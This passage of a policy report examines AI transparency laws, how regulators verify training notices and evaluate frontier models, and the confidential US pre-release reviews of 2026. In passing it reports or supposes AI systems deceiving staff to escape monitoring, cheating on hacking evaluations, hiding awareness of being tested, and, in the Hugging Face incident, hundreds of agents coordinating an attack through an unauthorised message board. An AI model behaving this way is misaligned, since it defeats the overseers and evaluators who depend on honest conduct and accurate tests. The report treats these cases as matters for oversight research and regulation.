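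The government could then act only if the danger were foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend its development, release or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico.

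Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these limits might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, because a court could protect a company from arbitrary treatment. CNA notes that in 2026 the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The requirement that catastrophe be imminent is harder to defend, because by then a judge might have only hours to decide.

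These bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-six is four short of the 60 votes most Senate bills need, and both totals are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In September, President Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation. The same roundup suggests that states may move faster than Congress.

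### Reporting how far AI develops AI

A company that uses AI to build new models may progress faster without making any one training run larger. The SAFE AI draft addresses this most directly. It would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a more capable model to help improve its successors has a similar purpose. To enforce either rule, officials would need to know how much of the research AI was already doing.

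The easiest figure to collect is the share of code that AI writes, but it is a poor guide to speed. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of the time on a Larkfield project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.37

The gain is about 37 percent, even if AI writes nearly all the code. Other steps, such as waiting for experiments to finish, now take up most of the time. If agents also learned to choose better experiments, progress could speed up sharply while the share of AI-written code barely changed.

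*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes several better measures, including how spending is split between computing and staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. It recommends that companies and outside research groups start tracking such measures, with government support.

Larkfield could add a few of these measures to its quarterly summary of internal risks. It might report, for example, that agents working without step-by-step approval had used 5 percent of its research computing in one quarter and 25 percent in the next. That increase would give officials a good reason to visit, though it would not prove that research was five times as automated, because some of those agents might be doing useless work. A regular report is more suitable than one tied to training runs, since automation can increase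 between runs. The exact figures would be valuable to competitors, so the case for keeping them confidential is stronger than the case for hiding the fact that a company has filed them.

### A model that stays inside its developer

If Larkfield sold Heron to customers a few weeks after finishing it, a sceptic could make a fairly good argument that these other reports make notice of training unnecessary. Officials would lose time to prepare, but they would soon receive better information, because a release report contains test results while a notice contains little more than a plan.

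Suppose instead that Larkfield trains Heron in 2028, when all three state laws fully apply. Pretraining runs from 1 June to 5 July. Larkfield's engineers begin using the model on 1 August, and customers get access on 1 February 2029. The public report is due that day, 245 days after training began and 184 days after the engineers started using Heron. During those six months, the model could help design its successor.

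The internal-use summaries narrow this gap. If Larkfield files at the end of each quarter, the September summary would arrive 60 days after internal use began. A June summary could mention Heron if Larkfield had already assessed it, but the laws do not require Larkfield to finish an assessment by then. If staff discovered on 15 September that Heron had been deceiving them to escape monitoring, and the incident was serious enough to qualify, Larkfield would have to notify New York and Illinois by 18 September and California by 30 September. An employee responsible for managing such risks could also alert the authorities, and SB 53 prohibits retaliation if the employee reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger to the public. All these channels depend on someone inside Larkfield recognising the danger.

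Larkfield might also never release Heron. It could train a smaller model on Heron's answers, using far less than 10^26 FLOP, and sell that model instead. None of the three states would then require a public report on Heron, however long the company used it.

Some campaigners want models examined earlier. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The signatories did not identify the incidents, so it is hard to judge how much the companies had withheld. But they proposed independent examination before internal as well as external use, which would deal with most of Heron's six hidden months.

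A state could partly achieve this by requiring the company to submit the internal-use summary before staff start using a model, and to name the model and state how much computation was used to train it. Officials would then hear about Heron by 1 August instead of 30 September. If Larkfield intended to sell Heron in Europe, the European rules would require a notice on 15 March, which would still reach officials 139 days earlier, before training had begun.

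## How a regulator checks a notice and reviews a model

Suppose Larkfield files its notice for Heron on 15 March, well before pretraining starts. Officials record the notice, check it for gaps, compare it with other evidence and decide whether to examine the model. If they do, they obtain access, run tests, send Larkfield the findings and act on them. Most notices need not lead to a review.

### Receiving the notice and checking its figures

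Officials first have to establish when the notice arrived, since later deadlines may depend on it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for this in evaluations and enforcement cases. Companies submit electronically signed files, which count as received on the day the Commission acknowledges them. A file that will not open or contains malware does not count, but officials must promptly tell the sender and allow time to correct it. A notification law could copy most of these rules, but it should make the receipt automatic so that Larkfield doesn't miss a deadline because an official was slow to reply.

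An official can then check whether the figures agree with one another. At 40 percent of peak speed, one of Heron's chips performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP should take about 84 million chip-hours. If the notice gave 120 million chip-hours, either the chips would be running at only 28 percent of peak or the run would be larger than Larkfield stated. The official should ask for an explanation, which may be innocent.

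### Comparing the notice with other evidence

A set of wrong figures can still be consistent, so officials also need evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own form. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European, British and former American arrangements all relied on companies' own figures for computation. None had an independent technical way to check them. Several sources could help, though none is complete:

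| Source | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's customer records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | What the customer computed, and any work done elsewhere |
| Energy data | Whether a site draws enough power for a large run | Which model is in training, if any |
| Audit of training logs | Whether a declared run happened as described | Whether the log covers everything |
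| Whistleblowers | Plans, decisions and omissions | Anything they did not see |
| Counters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | What the operations were for |

**Cloud records** are usable now, because providers already collect most of this information for billing. A provider can also verify a customer's identity and owners, and warn officials when the customer's chip-hours approach a threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be about seven million chip-hours on Heron's chips. Ansari also describes software that used such records to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when a customer tries to disguise its workload.

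**Energy data** can show whether a declared run is physically plausible. Heron's chips would draw about 70 megawatts at full power, so a site that never used more than ten could not be training the model at the stated speed. A meter might also detect training because power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this in simulations with synthetic data. A meter for a whole facility detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Other work with a similar power pattern can also set off the alarm. Each observation lasted five minutes, so at that rate a site with no large training run would produce about three false alarms a day, and a single alarm would justify only checking a longer record.

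**Logs** allow a more detailed check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its workloads and shows that most of its chip-hours did not go into a large training run. Larkfield's cluster can supply about 73 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If Larkfield accounted for all but two million of these, the rest could have performed at most 7 × 10^24 FLOP, even at the chips' peak speed.

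An auditor can test whether the register is truthful by repeating part of a declared run in a data centre that both sides trust. For example, the auditor could start from a saved copy of Heron's parameters, redo the next stretch of training, and check whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. Repeating a thousandth of Heron's pretraining on 1,000 chips would take about three and a half days.

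**Whistleblowers** can report facts that no meter records, such as a manager's decision not to file. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a tool for their reports, along with channels for complaints and for companies that build on others' models. The law has to define carefully what employees may safely report. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal that would protect people who report "severe risks" but does not define the phrase. A court might not consider a failure to file a severe risk, so a notification law should list it separately.

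**Counters on chips** are the least ready. Some Nvidia chips already count their operations, but those counters were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure system would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so a law passed in 2027 will have to work without one.

### Deciding which models to examine

A mismatch between the notice and outside records is a good reason to investigate further. Officials might also choose a model for review because its training run is unusually large, the developer's security seems weak, or an earlier model caused an accident. It would be sensible to pick a few more at random, so that no company can assume it will avoid review by filing an ordinary-looking notice.

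A regulator that wants to look further does not have to test the model straight away. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The AI Office works in roughly this way. It begins with technical discussions about compliance, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those are not enough, officials can formally request documents. Christoph explains that they can evaluate the model itself if the documents leave questions open or if the Commission's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk.

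### What evaluators need

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide an evaluator's needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model and read its answers, with little background information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
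| AL2 | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities behind each token, with substantial information | A large gain in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect and retrain the model, with comprehensive information | A very large gain, or a release that depends on the result |

Deeper access to a model reduces the chance that a reviewer will miss a danger. Policy Gradients describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams of auditors to find it. The teams with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Deeper access matters more when a model can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, argues that evaluators need to look inside such a model because it may not mention that it suspects a test, even in its written reasoning.

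Evaluators also need a version of Heron with fewer safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack on a power grid, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or was trained to refuse. Testing a version trained without refusals shows whether it has the ability, and trying to bypass the ordinary version's safeguards then shows how well they work. Developers frequently supply versions with fewer safeguards to CAISI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

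Larkfield's own test results save evaluators time by showing which dangers the company has examined. Evaluators can repeat a few important tests and spend the rest of their effort on what the company left out. They are still often short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. Longer access also protects developers from false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a surprising result before reporting it.

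Under the European rules, the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including parameters, source code and the computers that run the model. It must specify the technical means of access and a time limit. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for Larkfield to learn which tests officials are using and train a later model to pass them.

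### What a pass can and cannot show

If Heron breaks into a test network, evaluators know that it can do so under those conditions. A failure to break in tells them less. Suppose Heron fails in all of n independent attempts. With 95 percent confidence, its true success rate p is below roughly

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 60 failures, then, the rate could still be as high as 5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts against a similar network would have a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Even after 300 failures, the rate could be as high as 1 percent, which would give the same attacker about a 63 percent chance.

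Letting the model make more attempts, or work longer on each one, costs more money. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A well-funded attacker might therefore achieve more with Heron than an evaluator on a small budget did.

Test results may also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that cheats may reach the answer without using the skill being tested, so evaluators have to read records of its attempts as well as count successes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results apply much beyond the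 specific settings of the test.

A pass is therefore a claim about one version of Heron with particular tools, safeguards and spending limits. The record should state these, along with anything the evaluators asked for but did not get. If Larkfield later gives Heron more powerful tools or trains it further, officials should ask whether the old result still applies.

### Reporting the findings and acting on them

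Larkfield should see the findings before officials make a final decision, since it may be able to correct an error or explain a strange result. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. A company can also object to the choice of an outside expert on grounds of independence or competence.

If three weeks is too long to wait, for example because a model is already helping people attack hospitals, the Commission can order temporary measures before opening proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. To do so, it must find initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. In a less urgent case, Larkfield might offer to add a safeguard or limit Heron to approved customers, and the Commission can make that promise binding. It can also restrict sales or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

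### The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Leading developers let it examine models before release, though Ansari points out that no statute requires them to. A company that disliked the institute's findings could decline to submit its next model, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

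It nevertheless publishes a lot. Its Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of testing in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In July 2026 alone it published work on cheating in tests and on attacks against developers' internal monitoring systems. A joint assessment with CAISI found that the model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Much of this helps outsiders understand AI in general, but they cannot learn from a report on trends whether a particular unreleased model did well.

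The AI Office, by contrast, can compel access and punish a refusal, but the unit that oversees the most advanced models is small. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

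So far, the office's published work on reviews is mostly about method. In October 2026 it published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It is planning a January workshop on evaluators who work inside companies, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about how long such evaluators should stay, what they may publish and when a company may redact it. The office does not appear to have published an evaluation of any named model.

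### Government, paid and independent evaluators

An agency with too few specialists can have outsiders do some of the work. The simplest way is for Larkfield to hire a firm, as companies hire financial auditors, but then the firm depends on Larkfield for its next contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. Assessors may also own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them later.

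Khan questions whether a private market of assessors is necessary. Governments usually rely on private firms when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators do not need Larkfield's fees and can more easily use classified information about weapons. But an agency will probably have to recruit from the companies it reviews, since few other people have the experience, and a government may have political reasons to favour or punish a developer. Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

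Independent nonprofits avoid some of these problems if they have secure funding. Their best recent work has come from embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

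These visits show that embedded work is feasible and can find faults, but they were too brief and narrow to establish that either company was safe. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if a company tried to deceive the auditors.

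More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such work credible. An evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on the findings. It should control its own report, subject only to temporary redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. It should also be protected from retaliation, because a company that dislikes a report could otherwise sue the evaluator or cut off its funding.

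A mixed arrangement seems best for a notification system. Officials could choose the evaluator and pay it from a fee on all frontier developers, so Larkfield would still help fund the work but could not pick a lenient firm. The evaluator should also be able to tell officials directly if it discovers an unreported run. Charnock and colleagues would send serious concerns to a government body when a company's own oversight had failed, but a missing notice is a simple legal breach, so there is little reason to wait for that failure.

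### If the deadline passes before the review is finished

A mandatory review before release can have little effect if officials run out of time. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period set by statute. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed the deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

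Khan objects that such a rule has the least force when the agency is most overloaded. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agency has 40 evaluators who each spend 40 weeks a year on reviews, giving it 1,600 evaluator-weeks. If a thorough review occupies ten people for eight weeks, or 80 evaluator-weeks, the agency can complete 20 a year:

| Models submitted in a year | Evaluator-weeks needed | Reviews left unfinished |
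|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,200 | None |
| 20 | 1,600 | None |
| 30 | 2,400 | 10 |

With 30 models, the agency could instead meet every deadline by cutting each review to about 53 evaluator-weeks, but it would then have weaker evidence that the models were safe.

Even 15 models can be too many if they arrive together. The agency has four teams of ten. If six companies submit models on the same day, four reviews finish on day 56 and the other two have to wait until then to begin. Suppose Heron is one of those two, and the legal deadline is day 60:

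| Rule | What happens to Heron |
|---|---|
| Release by default | Larkfield can release it on day 60, four days into testing |
| Hold by default | It waits until at least day 112, and longer if officials fall behind |
| One extension of 60 days | It waits until day 112 if the review finishes on time, and until day 120 at most |

Release by default protects Larkfield from a slow or hostile agency. It also weakens Larkfield's incentive to cooperate, since a late document might prevent officials from finishing their review before the deadline. The countdown should therefore start only when the agency has a complete file and working access to the model.

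Hold by default puts safety first when the agency is overloaded, but it turns the review into licensing. If Heron would earn $5 million a day, waiting from day 60 to day 112 would cost $260 million in revenue. A government could also stop a company it disliked by not reviewing its file, without having to defend a refusal in court.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which seems the best of the three. The agency would get more time when it needed it, but Larkfield would know the latest possible date. To prevent routine delay, the law could allow only one extension and require officials to give the company written reasons. An extension alone would not let officials stop a model that does badly, so the law would need to give them that power separately. The European system relies on the Commission's power to intervene and does not make release wait for a review.

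More staff would make the choice less important. Handling 30 models a year would take 60 evaluators instead of 40. At an assumed $400,000 each, the extra 20 would cost $8 million a year, a small part of the roughly $100 million that Khan says an early House draft implied for CAISI. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, because AI companies compete for the same people and pay more. Early notice would at least give the agency more time.

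## The American government's confidential reviews of 2026

In 2026 the American government examined some of the most advanced AI models before the public could use them. No federal law required developers to submit a model, and no rule required officials to publish what they found. The agreements with developers and the presidential order behind the later reviews are on the public record. Much of the other information about the reviews comes from unnamed officials and executives, or from one side's allegations in a lawsuit, so the source of each claim matters.

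### CAISI's agreements and assessments

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Confidential results were therefore normal before President Trump returned to office.

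Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later renamed the unit, which renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that some of the unit's more than 40 evaluations covered unreleased leading models. Specialists from other agencies could take part in evaluations, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

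Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The department and the White House did not immediately reply to questions. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, later cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order.

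CAISI had been publishing some of its work, including an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, that NIST posted in the spring. The Journal's sources said the June instruction to stop publishing came from National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials, and applied while agencies carried out the new order.

If officials gave that instruction, it did not end all publication. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint study of the model's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements, so these two publications are weak evidence of what CAISI would have released about an American partner's model.

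The Journal's sources also described a struggle for control. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In April, the White House had asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign after only days as head of CAISI. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied on the record that the entire administration was "working closely together". If the anonymous accounts are right, officials may have wanted CAISI to be quiet partly because they wanted to run the reviews themselves.

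### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. CBS News reports that he had called off an earlier signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. According to Tom's Hardware, the final order gives the government 30 days of access to new models, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to advance American AI while strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

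Section 3(a) of the White House's text of the order sets up a classified hacking benchmark for deciding which models get the "covered frontier model" label. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) controls the label. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet it.

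Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model. The developer can work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the release to those partners, which may happen well before the public release. Suppose Heron is a covered model and Larkfield plans to give it to several banks and power companies on 1 October. Officials could have access from 1 September. Larkfield might release Heron to the public in November, but the order does not regulate that date.

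The order sets no standard for passing the review, does not require a written conclusion, and provides no procedure to follow if officials find a serious danger on the 29th day. It requires protection for developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but does not require anyone to publish the outcome. A company could therefore complete the review without any document that an outsider would recognise as a pass or a fail.

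Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, does limit the government, but only narrowly. It does not remove powers the government has under other laws, including export controls. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court.

In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, argued that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all", because the NSA decides through a test that companies cannot see or contest. He acknowledged that a company could decline to hand over its model. The order itself attaches few direct consequences to the label. Whether a company could safely decline depended on how officials used their other powers.

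### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 in June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its export-control powers against Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit for government records, alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with a 12 June directive. As a result, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped worldwide. The complaint adds that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

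These are a plaintiff's allegations, but they have some outside support. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites a lawsuit by another company, Legion LegalTech, and an article by Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side in the case, notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

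Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to a limited group of trusted partners designated by government agencies. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Lawfare dates their return to 1 July. Protect Democracy describes no test result that explains either the suspension or its end. From its account, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed a fault, officials accepted new safeguards, or the original concern was mistaken.

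OpenAI also limited a launch in the same month. The Protect Democracy brief cites a CNBC report of 26 June that the company had restricted new models to trusted partners at the government's request. Lawfare identifies the model as GPT-5.6. There was no public order. Protect Democracy's complaint alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government, but only "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes this without direct knowledge.

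Neither case was a review under the voluntary framework, which was not finished until the end of July. The two cases probably still influenced it, since any company deciding in August whether to take part would have known about Anthropic's experience. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

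This makes Lawfare's description of the arrangement as licensing in practice fairly persuasive, though the evidence is incomplete. The Anthropic case shows that officials could make a company withdraw a model on very short notice, but no public account describes a company suffering consequences for declining a framework review.

### A framework that only some companies saw

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been finished by its deadline. The official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, but did not name them.

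Officials held meetings with invited companies the next day. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the participants, and Axios' sources said Nvidia staff were there too. Officials showed the final text but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even participants had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

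The decision to keep the text private also emerged on 4 August. Axios reported it, citing three unnamed sources, and people familiar with the meeting told Semafor the same. Semafor's sources also said that officials planned a public event that month to promote the framework.

Some of the contents leaked almost immediately. People briefed on the meetings gave this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

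- The framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, instead of a single responsible office.
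- Companies should submit models that are close to their public form, not early versions.

That last point is a sensible way to make tests realistic, but it also makes the review late. If Larkfield's engineers had used Heron internally for five months, officials would first examine it after much of the risk from that use had either passed or led to harm.

The reported definition of a covered model is also hard to reconcile with the order, which uses a classified hacking test to determine whether a model is covered. In September, one source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework might use the looser description to decide which models to test and the NSA's benchmark to decide which are covered. Outsiders cannot tell without the text, and some participants evidently couldn't either. Axios' sources said it was still unclear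 how to approach the government and who would review the models.

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are exempt. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. However, Mitchell reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending it to open models. If officials made that change privately, a small developer that had not attended the meetings might not know the framework now applied to its work.

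The final version also lacked a process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents involving unreleased models, according to Axios' September sources. The attack on Hugging Face was such an incident, since OpenAI was still testing the models internally. The public learned the details from OpenAI, which published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and from the outside evaluators it had invited, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own analysis the same day. The evaluators examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, with about 700 taking part in the attack, according to Protect Democracy's complaint.

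Those reports appeared about six weeks after the attack, which is good evidence that a company can publish a detailed account of a serious security failure fairly quickly. They are weaker evidence that the government could do the same with its reviews, because OpenAI did not have to protect a classified test that officials intended to reuse.

### Astra, and what each case left unknown

By early September, OpenAI's Astra was the only model publicly confirmed to have been submitted for review under the new arrangement. The stakes were high because Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest risk threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios reported. Sam Altman said close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved, according to CBS News. His remark suggests CAISI had a role, but he did not explicitly say so in the published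 comments.

OpenAI released Astra, so the government evidently did not block it. Altman called the process "productive," which could be true whether the review found no problems, found a serious one that OpenAI fixed, or led to a disagreement that officials decided not to press. Other companies could have completed reviews without announcing them, since neither they nor the government had to disclose participation.

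| Model | Government action | What the public learned | What remained undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls from 12 to 30 June | Anthropic had to suspend access, then restored it in stages | The trusted partners and how officials chose them |
| GPT-5.6 | A request in June to limit the launch | OpenAI initially restricted access to vetted partners | The partners and the terms of any agreement |
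| Astra | Review before release | OpenAI submitted the model and found the process productive | The review outcome and any changes that followed |

These three cases involved different degrees of compulsion, so counting them as examples of the same policy would be misleading. Commerce compelled Anthropic, while OpenAI accepted a request over GPT-5.6 and submitted Astra to a process described as voluntary. A person might reasonably trust the Astra arrangement and object to the Anthropic one, or think that compelling Anthropic made the Astra submission less voluntary.

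### The lawsuit for the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The act lets anyone request federal records but exempts several kinds of information. The group wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the government's legal authority.

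It asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The June order had called for the clearinghouse, and the White House launched it on 14 July without naming the participating companies.

The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, before any of the four agencies had released a record. In its request for a quick court order, Protect Democracy argued that each new model was subject to rules that the public could not examine "in time to matter". It also noted that legal protections for companies that shared cybersecurity information would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. Legislators would have to decide whether to renew these protections, on which GOLD EAGLE depended, without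 knowing how GOLD EAGLE worked.

The Information reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September. Their joint report to the court on 15 September narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms given to companies joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. There is no sign that the government produced any documents that month.

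On 30 October the cyber director's office, writing for all four defendants, refused to release anything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the letter and its index, a list that describes each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. The 30 records ran to 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for refusal |
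|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and protection of internal advice and communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Protection of internal advice and communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same statute, and confidential business information |

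The index reveals some details about the secret records. The framework is only seven pages long, which fits participants' complaints that it left basic questions unanswered. The messages to companies identified partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The first was dated more than a month before the framework, so officials were deciding who could have early access while they were still writing the rules. The number of reviews can't be determined from the 28 messages, because many of them could concern the same model.

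The government cited only the draft order for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That draft, which officials wrote nine days before President Trump signed the final order, included a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, perhaps because the agencies had no such document in their files or because the search missed it.

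The national security exemption applies to properly classified information, but in August the White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone, which suggested that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified some or all of the text later. A judge could examine the document privately to decide whether the exemption applies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by 6 November.

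### Reasons for secrecy, and who objected

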